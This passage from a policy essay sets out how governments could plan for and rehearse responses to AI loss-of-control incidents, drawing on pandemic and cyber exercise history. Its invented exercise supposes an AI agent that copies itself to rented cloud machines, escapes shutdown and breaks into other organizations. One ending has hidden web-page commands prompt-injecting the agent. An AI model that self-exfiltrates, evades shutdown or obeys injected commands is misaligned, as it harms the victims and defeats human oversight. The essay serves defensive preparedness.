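The next step is a list of capabilities. Each one pairs an action with a target, as in "contain" and "deployment", which means cutting off a model that is already in use. The paper lists 65 of them. For every scenario, raters write down their reasons and then judge each capability on five points:

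- Applicable (A): does the scenario create a need for it? If not, the rater stops here.
- Deployable (D): could a competent government do it in time without special preparation?
- Necessary (N): would the response fail without it?
- Effectiveness (E): from 1, about the same as doing nothing, to 3, changing the course of the crisis.
- Externalities (X): from 1, only money and effort, to 3, severe harm to other people.

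The first three are yes-or-no tests, and the last two are rated on scales. The government picks a decision rule that reflects its priorities and calculates the share of scenarios in which a capability satisfies the rule. The raters do not combine the five results into a total score, because high effectiveness could then obscure a measure's side effects.

Here is an invented example with two capabilities and four scenarios:

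| Scenario | Mobilizing agencies | Cutting off a deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | N no, E 2, X 1 | N yes, E 3, X 2 |
| 2 | N no, E 2, X 1 | Not applicable |
| 3 | N yes, E 2, X 1 | N yes, E 3, X 3 |
| 4 | N no, E 2, X 2 | N no, E 1, X 2 |

The rules then give these results:

| Decision rule | Condition | Mobilizing agencies | Cutting off a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regret | A yes, E at least 2, X at most 2 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
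| Decisive only | E 3, X at most 2 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Do no harm | E at least 2, X 1 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| No substitute | N yes, E at least 2 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

A cautious government would put mobilization first, while one that cared only about decisive measures would put the cutoff first. The paper's fifth rule applies the "no substitute" test to scenarios that threaten human existence.

The pilot produced a similar pattern. Mobilizing institutions came near the top under most rules but qualified in only 4 percent of scenarios under the decisive-only rule. Containing deployed AI had the highest share under that rule, at 32 percent. In the loss-of-control scenarios, 62 percent of the ratings were for a capability that the government would need and could not produce on the spot, compared with 36 percent in the cyber scenarios.

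A short calculation shows why it is alarming that one loss-of-control scenario needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities. If each of the 12 works with a probability of 90 percent, and they fail independently, the chance that all of them work is:

0.9¹² ≈ 28%

To have a 90 percent chance overall, each would need to work about 99.1 percent of the time, so fixing one or two weak points would hardly help.

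These results are fragile because the team rated so few of the capabilities and did the rating itself. A full matrix of 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios has 1,820 pairs and would require up to 9,100 judgments from each rater. Many of those would be informed guesses, because no government has tried most of these measures against an AI. The choice of questions also limits what the team can learn from the method. Giving every scenario equal weight is a judgment too, since the ranking then depends on which scenarios are in the library.

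I would use the pilot to check a draft playbook, not to set a budget from its percentages. Planners can take each scenario and see whether the playbook's entries cover every capability that has no substitute. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot be used to write the triggers. They do recommend two inexpensive steps, assigning a lead institution for each class of crisis and checking the government's contacts with laboratories, cloud companies and allied regulators before it needs them.

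### Whether AI needs its own plan

Many emergency managers would prefer to add a few pages to the plans they already have. A hospital that loses its patient records needs the same generators, ambulances and paper forms whether the cause is a criminal, a faulty update or an AI agent. FEMA (2023), the US disaster agency, took this approach in its guide to cyberattacks. The guide helps local officials write a cyber plan or annex, and focuses on local effects and whom to call. China's national plan lists AI security alongside earthquakes and epidemics (*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, 2025). In *Thought for the week*, Hengesbaugh (2026) similarly advises companies to update the crisis plans they have already tested, and observes that few have done so for AI.

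Making small additions to existing plans keeps one set of phone numbers and one chain of command, and lets staff practice the plan in ordinary emergencies. NIST, NSA and CISA also lean toward this approach, since their October practices refer throughout to an existing cybersecurity framework.

But an addition to a playbook is useful only if it changes the assumption behind the problem. According to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, the incident half of CISA's current playbooks for federal agencies applies to confirmed or suspected malicious activity. If an AI agent broke into a system, that half would no longer apply once officials learned that nobody had told the agent to do it. In the Medicare case, Australia's cyber procedures worked as designed, but the warning still took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

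Gruetzemacher calls loss of control a distinct policy domain that needs its own planning, and Wasil and colleagues want formal plans for specific AI scenarios. They are right about the severe cases, because ordinary cyber plans have no steps for finding copies of a model or deciding which data centers to shut down. But a serious drawback of a separate plan is that officials would have to know they were facing an AI incident before they opened it, and in the first hour they often won't.

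A single annex shared by all existing plans would avoid most of this. The cyber, health, energy and transport plans would each list the AI triggers and refer to the same few pages of containment steps and contacts. Loss of control would get a longer section of its own. At the international level, Chatham House similarly suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI without a new treaty.

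### Clarke's charge of fantasy

The sociologist Lee Clarke would doubt all of these plans. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), he argued that organizations facing an unprecedented disaster often write "fantasy documents", which look like operational plans but mainly reassure the public, and sometimes the planners, that experts have the danger under control.

One of Clarke's cases was the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989. The industry's plan for Prince William Sound promised to get equipment to a stricken tanker within about five hours, but the barge that carried it was out of service and took about 14 hours to arrive. Clarke also studied plans to evacuate Long Island after a nuclear accident and American cities before a nuclear war. Planners made such tasks seem manageable by comparing them with familiar ones, like moving people out of the way of a storm. Comparing a loss of control over AI to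 a very large cyberattack could easily have the same effect.

In partial reply, Kotila and colleagues argue that the planning process matters as much as the document because it teaches people what they and their partners can do. A good process does teach this, but a year of meetings can also leave everyone with the same mistaken beliefs about what they can do.

It is more convincing to judge a plan step by step. Developers have ended runs and withdrawn models, cloud companies suspend accounts every day, and CISA has ordered agencies to disconnect software. A playbook can rely on those steps. Nobody has removed a hostile AI from the world's computers or deliberately shut down a continent's power supply, and Clarke's criticism applies fully to a plan that promises either. Planners could mark each step as done in a real emergency, done in an exercise or never done. Officials should keep the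 untried steps as a list of work to do and leave them out of any public assurance.

Plans can also become fantasies when no one updates them. The US cyber incident plan went eight years without substantive revision. Each playbook entry should therefore have an expiry date, like the powers it contains.

### A sample entry

This entry is for the United States and uses current agencies. The times and the division of authority are suggestions. Several steps are requests because CISA cannot order a private company to shut down a model.

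| **Trigger** | **Nobody can locate or stop a running AI agent** |
|---|---|
| Evidence needed | A credible report from a developer, cloud company, victim or agency that a highly capable agent is running and nobody can locate or stop it. Proof of harm or of the cause is not needed. |
| Who declares it | CISA's senior duty officer, within 15 minutes. Severity is at least level 3. |
| Lead and deputy | CISA leads until the two-hour review. The FBI's cyber duty officer takes over if CISA's does not answer within ten minutes. |
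| Act at once | Save logs before restarting anything. Ask the developer to pause every test run of the model (24 hours). Ask cloud companies to isolate machines that match the developer's list (24 hours). Order federal civilian agencies to block the listed addresses (48 hours). Each step lapses at the time shown unless the lead renews it in writing. |
| Ask first | The president or a named deputy must approve any attempt to withdraw a whole model from the public or restrict wider networks. |
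| Call within 30 minutes | The developer's incident lead, the major cloud companies, the FBI, the NSA, NIST's AI center, the White House Situation Room and the military command center. Each has two numbers on the attached card. |
| Messages | Drafts for cloud companies, likely victims, other governments and the public, each with a correction. Leave the cause blank until the first review. |
| If email is unsafe | Use the telephone numbers and code word on the card. If telephones fail, send one person from each agency to the meeting place printed there. |
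| Reviews | After two hours and six hours. If the agent is still running and nobody can stop it, the White House takes the lead. |
| Stand down when | Investigators have accounted for every known copy and closed the access it used, monitors have found no trace for seven days, and an outside expert has checked the evidence. The lead signs the order. Monitoring continues for 90 days. |
| Expiry | This entry lapses six months after the last night-time test of its phone numbers. |

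## Testing the playbook in exercises

Nobody will know whether people can meet the times in the sample entry until they try. Governments often rehearse their emergency plans, and a few rehearsals came shortly before a real emergency of the same kind. Participants in those few found serious problems, but governments were much less reliable about fixing them.

### Two rehearsals for a pandemic

In October 2016, more than 950 people in Britain took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a "swan flu" pandemic. According to Public Health England's report on the exercise, *Annex B* (2020), most players worked from their usual desks by telephone and email, and ministers and officials held four mock COBR meetings. The scenario began in the seventh week of a pandemic that could affect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. A vaccine was on order but had not arrived.

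The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a similar exercise, Crimson Contagion, over four days in August 2019. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) lists 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals among the participants. In the scenario, a new bird flu had started in China and reached the United States through Chicago, and forecasters expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die.

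| | Exercise Cygnus, 2016 | Crimson Contagion, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments felt left out of some decisions, such as when to release a stockpiled antiviral drug. | HHS was in charge but could not assign tasks to other departments, and it lacked the money to pay them for help. |
| Supplies | Players had no guidance on whom to treat once antivirals ran low. Local responders doubted that care homes could take the patients hospitals planned to send them. | The country could not make enough masks, needles or vaccines. Players were unsure how the Defense Production Act could help. |
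| Communication | One health body warned that hospitals would soon be full while another told the public that the country was well prepared. | HHS and the disaster agency, FEMA, each sent its own briefings to the White House. States did not know which channel to use for requests and reports. |

Public Health England concluded that British plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands" of a severe pandemic. Some plans referred to organizations that had closed. Others existed only in the memories of staff who had worked on the 2009 swine flu response, and those staff were leaving.

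The exercises in both countries also started about seven weeks into the emergency, with Crimson Contagion beginning 47 days after the first American case. Players therefore never had to recognize the disease or decide whether to try to stop it while cases were few, which were the decisions officials found hardest in the early weeks of the 2020 pandemic.

### What governments had fixed by 2020

Britain had more than three years between Cygnus and Covid. A committee of ministers discussed the exercise in February 2017 and asked for a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to act on it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) found that the committee did not mention the exercise's main conclusion at that meeting and never met again. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus were still incomplete.

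Officials had moved much of the staff to planning for a no-deal exit from the European Union. Oliver Dowden, then a minister, argued that this work had made the government "match fit" because it had recruited about 15,000 people it could redeploy. The Inquiry accepted that the work had some benefits, but found that the board would have missed its deadline anyway.

The lessons officials did complete were useful. They had drafted a pandemic bill, and Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 20th October 2020* (2020) reproduces a minister's statement that the draft gave the government proposals it could quickly adapt. Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in March 2020, within a week of its introduction. Drafting a bill is easier than expanding the care home workforce, because a few lawyers can write it and it costs little until it is needed.

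In November 2020, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Annex A* (2020) said that the government had accepted every recommendation and that actions on all 22 "have been taken forward". This does not strictly contradict the Inquiry's count, because officials can take an action forward without completing it.

Even a government that had acted fully on all 22 lessons from Cygnus would have been poorly prepared for Covid. The organizers had not designed the exercise to examine how to prevent a disease from spreading widely, and the Inquiry found that no exercise in any of the four nations had tried mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. The lessons also reached too few people. Only eight of 42 local emergency partnerships took part, and the association representing local councils obtained the report only in 2020, through another body's legal action.

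The American agencies had far less time. HHS dated its final report January 2020, the month the United States confirmed its first Covid case. According to GAO's *Biodefense* (2021), an audit by the congressional watchdog, HHS and FEMA officials said they had been unable to fix the problems before the pandemic began, but they fixed some during it. On March 13, 2020, agencies issued an adapted pandemic plan that clarified how the response would work with either HHS or FEMA in the lead. On the same day, President Trump declared a nationwide emergency under the main disaster law, the Stafford Act. Players in August 2019 had been unsure whether that law could cover a pandemic.

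### Eligible Receiver and the Pentagon's networks

An exercise in June 1997 had more effect. Pentagon slides in the National Security Archive's *Exercise Eligible Receiver 97* describe it as the first large-scale test of the military's ability to respond to an attack on its information systems. A team from the NSA played hackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) reports that the team used ordinary equipment and tools from the internet to get into Defense Department networks and seriously degrade command and control. The team's chief targeting officer recalled that the defenders were "on the run by the third day", although the attackers had used only about 30 percent of what they had.

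The scenario also included physical attacks. Players posing as North Korean special forces hijacked a real ship, and others staged attacks on satellite tracking sites in Guam and Hawaii. Major General Byron of the Marine Corps, an observer, noted that players found it hard to tell a crime from a directed attack, so they struggled to decide whether the military or the police should respond.

The closing slides in the National Security Archive's *Eligible Receiver 97-1* list follow-up tasks by responsible organization. The NSA had already handed over 80 percent of its list of weaknesses and expected to finish the rest by August 1. Senior commanders were due a briefing on June 25 and the defense secretary on July 3. The Joint Staff also planned to test the recommended fixes in later exercises.

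In December 1998 the Pentagon created a joint task force to defend its networks, and the task force later became part of US Cyber Command. Martelle says the exercise led directly to the task force's creation, but he also mentions Solar Sunrise, the teenagers' intrusions of February 1998. With only one case, nobody can say whether the Pentagon would have created the task force after the exercise if the intrusions hadn't happened.

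Officials may also have learned a misleading lesson from Eligible Receiver. They practiced against hackers sent by hostile states, and eight months later they suspected Iraq of the teenagers' intrusions. Rehearsing only attacks by states gives officials more practice at suspecting states, although the tension with Iraq may explain their suspicion on its own.

### Measured effects of exercises

Researchers know more about how exercises affect participants than about how they affect the response to a later emergency. Hsu and colleagues (2004) reviewed 21 studies of how hospitals train staff for mass casualties. They found drills helped staff learn procedures and exposed weaknesses in areas such as communication and patient flow, but they judged the evidence limited and called for more rigorous studies. Skryabina and colleagues (2017), in a broader review of health emergency exercises, found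 benefits mainly in participants' knowledge and in how prepared they felt.

People who feel prepared may still respond badly. A better test would compare responses to similar real emergencies in places that had and had not held exercises. Such comparisons are rare because major emergencies are rare and agencies that hold many exercises tend to have more money and staff to begin with.

GAO counted 74 exercises on biological emergencies between 2009 and 2019 that involved more than one federal department. It could not obtain a report or similar record for 32 of them, in some cases because the agency had never written one. In 19 reports on exercises and real outbreaks, it found 155 problems that crossed departmental lines, of which 106 (68 percent) concerned coordination or information sharing. Similar problems appeared throughout the decade, and many recurred during Covid.

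GAO examined a small sample and did not check whether agencies had fixed each problem, so its review cannot show that exercises fail. It found that departments had no regular way of examining their results together, which would explain why they kept discovering the same problems. According to a paper on the National Academies website, American agencies also have no standard method for such reviews, and worries about liability discourage frank ones. An AI developer's lawyers would also worry about liability.

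Exercises seem to help participants, and they can help governments that act on the results. Eligible Receiver and the British draft bill are examples of the second benefit, but in both cases the benefit also depended on work after the exercise.

### AI exercises since 2024

In June 2024, CISA held the federal government's first tabletop exercise on an AI security incident. In a tabletop exercise, players talk through how they would respond. More than 50 specialists from government and industry met at a Microsoft office in Virginia. A second exercise that September, at the company Scale AI in San Francisco, simulated an AI cyber incident in the financial sector. CISA drew on both exercises for its January 2025 guide to sharing information about such incidents.

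That is a respectable result in seven months. But both events were cybersecurity exercises, and the guide mainly covers threats and weaknesses that affect AI systems. It does not cover who would lead if an agent acted without instruction. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise came closer to that problem, though no government ran it.

Other governments have published little about their exercises. In a November 2026 assessment of 24 countries, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, found particularly clear gaps in incident reporting, learning from incidents, and cross-border exercises. Fewer than 30 percent of the countries had stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near-misses. The assessment relies on public information, so it would miss classified exercises. A secret exercise can still improve participants' habits, but it doesn't help a cloud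 company or a foreign duty officer who never hears the results.

### Designing an AI exercise

An AI exercise should begin with the first ambiguous report, because both pandemic exercises skipped that stage. Organizers should not tell the players the cause. If the invitation is titled "loss of control exercise", nobody will spend the first hour considering whether a foreign spy service is responsible, and the exercise will not test the decision that caused trouble in Sacramento and Indianapolis. Organizers can write two endings, make the first day's evidence fit both, and choose one at random on the second day.

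The developer should take part with its own security staff and at least one of its lawyers, since a lawyer's doubts may cause much of the delay in a real case. A foreign government should take part too. If a rival will not come, an ally can play its role. The ally's officials would work from a separate room and see only what they would learn from their own networks and the other side's messages, because players in one room tend to assume that everyone knows what they know.

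Exercises should test what happens when some important people are unreachable. On the morning of the exercise, organizers could draw three names by lot and tell those people to ignore their phones. This may annoy a minister who has cleared the day, but it shows whether deputies know they are supposed to step in.

Observers should record times instead of impressions: when somebody read the warning, when a lead accepted the job, when the developer answered, when each containment step took effect, and when the other government heard. "The call to the second cloud company took nine hours" is easier to compare with next year's exercise than "communication was good."

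Each finding then needs an owner, a deadline and a test that would show it has been fixed. Britain gave its findings to a board, and when the board stopped meeting, nobody else was required to finish the work. Matt Hancock, the health secretary from 2018, told the Inquiry he had found it reassuring that a structure existed. The owner should therefore be a person in a named post who reports to a minister until the fix passes its test.

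The Inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, though it conceded that exercises are expensive and distract ministers from more urgent work. Britain held a large one, Exercise Pegasus, in the fall of 2025. Three years is too long a gap between AI exercises, since AI systems and the companies' own procedures may change several times in between. A large exercise each year, with short unannounced tests of the phone lines every month, would be a reasonable start.

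### An invented exercise over 72 hours

Mengesha and colleagues suggest imagining that an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers, and asking who would detect this, which agency would be responsible for responding, whom that agency should consult and what legal powers it would need. The exercise below works through those questions on a timeline. Its figures are all invented except the delay in reading the email.

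A developer in country A is testing an agent. At hour 0 its staff discover that the agent has copied the model to rented machines and is using them to break into other organizations. They end the original run, but the copies continue. The agent has reached five organizations, three in country A and two in country B, and the number doubles every 12 hours until somebody has stopped all the copies:

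organizations affected after t hours = 5 × 2^(t/12)

The organizers know this number. The players know only what somebody has reported to them.

In the first run, the players use existing routines. The developer wants to finish its own investigation before asking the cloud companies for help, but it emails one affected agency in country A about a "security vulnerability". In the Medicare case, according to Information Age, staff got to a similar email almost 36 hours after it arrived, so the organizers use the same delay. They then allow the players 24 hours to work out what has happened, get approval and stop the copies.

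| Hour | Affected | Who knows | Who decides | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | The developer's security staff | Their manager, who ends the test run and has the email sent | Where all the copies are |
| 12 | 10 | The developer, and two victims that have noticed an intruder | Each victim, for its own network | That the intrusions are connected |
| 24 | 20 | Also country B's cyber center, which has traced an intrusion to data centers in country A | The center's director, who suspects country A's spies | That the intruder is an AI agent |
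| 36 | 40 | Also the staff who read the agency's mailbox | An analyst, who starts checking the flaw | That country B is affected too |
| 48 | 80 | Also country A's cyber agency, which calls the developer | The agency's head, who asks ministers for approval | Whether anybody directed the agent |
| 60 | 160 | Also ministers in both countries | Country A's ministers, whose approval has let the cloud companies finish stopping the copies | Whether country B believes the explanation |
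| 72 | 160 | Also the press | Ministers in both countries, separately | Whether a hidden copy remains |

By the time anybody opens the email, the copies have spread from five organizations to 40. This version also assumes a faster response than the one in Australia, where Services Australia's staff had not begun testing the flaw 72 hours after OpenAI's email arrived. On that timetable, the copies would still be spreading at hour 72 and would have reached 320 organizations.

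### The same 72 hours with a playbook

In the second run, the developer calls a staffed line. The duty officer can start narrow containment steps without asking permission and has working phone numbers for the cloud companies and country B. The organizers still arrange for the lead and one of the cloud companies not to answer.

| Hour | Affected | Who knows | Who decides | What is still unknown |
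|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | The developer and the duty officer | The duty officer, who declares an incident within 15 minutes. The deputy takes over when the lead does not answer. | The cause, and where all the copies are |
| 3 | 6 | Also most of the cloud companies, the known victims and country B's duty officer | The deputy, who asks for the listed machines to be isolated. Country B isolates its own victims. | Whether anybody directed the agent |
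| 6 | 7 | Also other developers, which are checking their records | The deputy, who sends somebody to the office of the silent cloud company | What is running on that company's machines |
| 12 | 10 | Also the last cloud company, which has now isolated its machines | The lead, who has taken over again | Whether the list of machines is complete |
| 24 | 10 | Also ministers and the public | The lead, who keeps the containment steps in force | Whether anybody directed the agent |
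| 72 | 10 | The same people, with fuller records | The lead, who refuses to stand down before seven quiet days have passed | Whether a hidden copy remains |

With the playbook, the spread stops 48 hours earlier, and country A tells country B about the agent before country B has formed its own theory. Some questions are still unsettled at hour 72.

The two improvements do not contribute equally. The staffed line saves the 36 hours in the mailbox. Pre-authorized steps and working phone numbers cut the time from reading the warning to stopping the copies from 24 hours to 12:

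| | Email read after 36 hours | Staffed line |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours to stop the copies | 160 organizations | 20 organizations |
| 12 hours to stop the copies | 80 organizations | 10 organizations |

The phone line alone cuts the total time by a factor of eight, and the pre-authorized steps halve it. A government that can fund only one of them this year should staff the phone line. But if approval were slower, with ministers taking three days to agree, authorizing the steps in advance would save more time.

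### How much depends on the growth rate

The playbook saves 48 hours however fast the agent spreads, but the number of organizations spared depends heavily on that speed. If the number of victims doubles every d hours, there will be 2^(48/d) times as many by the end of the response under existing routines as under the playbook.

| Assumed growth | Existing routines | Playbook | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
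| Doubles every 6 hours | 5,120 | 20 | 256 |
| Doubles every 12 hours | 160 | 10 | 16 |
| Doubles every 24 hours | 28 | 7 | 4 |
| Doubles every 48 hours | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Five more every 12 hours | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| No growth | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The factor of 16 is not a reliable estimate of how much a playbook would help. No public record shows an AI agent spreading steadily at any of these rates, and the Medicare agent did not spread from organization to organization over weeks. Growth would also slow as the agent ran out of targets. If only 50 organizations had the weakness it was exploiting, there would be 50 victims under existing routines, and the ratio would fall to five.

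The last row shows that if the agent stays where it is, the playbook spares no additional organizations. The playbook may still limit what the agent does to the first five and prevent a dispute with country B. The number of organizations is also a poor measure of harm, since one hospital may matter more than 100 shops.

A real exercise can replace the organizers' other assumptions, 24 hours in one run and 12 in the other, with observed times. If observers find that the players need 30 hours even with the playbook, the table should use 30. The ratio at a 12-hour doubling time would then fall from 16 to less than six.

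### If a hostile state is responsible

If the coin toss selects the other ending, the developer's staff discover at hour 30 that a web page the agent read during its test contained hidden commands to copy itself and break in. Because someone instructed the agent to do this, the event is no longer a control incident. At hour 60, intelligence officers report with moderate confidence that this person works for country C.

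Nothing in the first 12 hours changes, because the playbook's first steps do not depend on the cause. The count still stops at ten, but it does not stay there. Country C took its own copy of the model during the attack, and at hour 24 it starts again from computers that no cloud company in country A can isolate. Players now have to fix the weakness in the organizations that could be hit next. If that takes until hour 48, the number doubles twice more:

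10 × 2^(24/12) = 40

Under the playbook, the exercise therefore ends with 40 victims instead of ten. Under existing routines the total is still 160 at hour 72, but only because containment ended at hour 60 and, with the same 12-hour pause, country C would resume just as the exercise finished.

Officials who had suspected a state from the beginning would be right, and the intelligence agencies' older habits would help. In the first run, though, country B suspected the wrong state. If country B's ministers had acted on that suspicion at hour 24, they would have punished another victim of the same attack, which country C might have wanted.

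This ending tests whether players can change their minds. Observers should record how long players take to correct the label after hour 30, whether they tell country B, and whether they ask the intelligence agencies to take a larger role. They should also record whether anyone publicly accuses country C at hour 60 with only moderate confidence. In a harder version, country B is the culprit, and the players discover that they have been sending it their list of isolated machines for two days.

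### Turning the results into repairs

The exercise is worth its cost only if somebody repairs what went wrong. A list from the second run might look like this:

| Finding | Owner | Deadline | Closed when |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lead did not answer, and the deputy was unsure of her powers | Head of the incident desk | 7 days | A different deputy takes over within ten minutes in an unannounced test at night |
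| One cloud company took until hour 12 to isolate its machines | The company's security chief, with a named official | 30 days | The company isolates a harmless test machine within an hour of a call |
| Nobody knew who should tell the other developers what to look for | Head of the national AI institute | 30 days | Every developer on the list confirms that it can search for a sample set of account names |
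| Players took eight hours to tell country B about the hidden commands | Duty director at the foreign ministry | 60 days | Country B's desk receives a corrected message within an hour in a joint test |

Only the version with a hostile state would produce the fourth finding. Organizers should run both endings over time, because a government that had practiced only one would learn to expect it.
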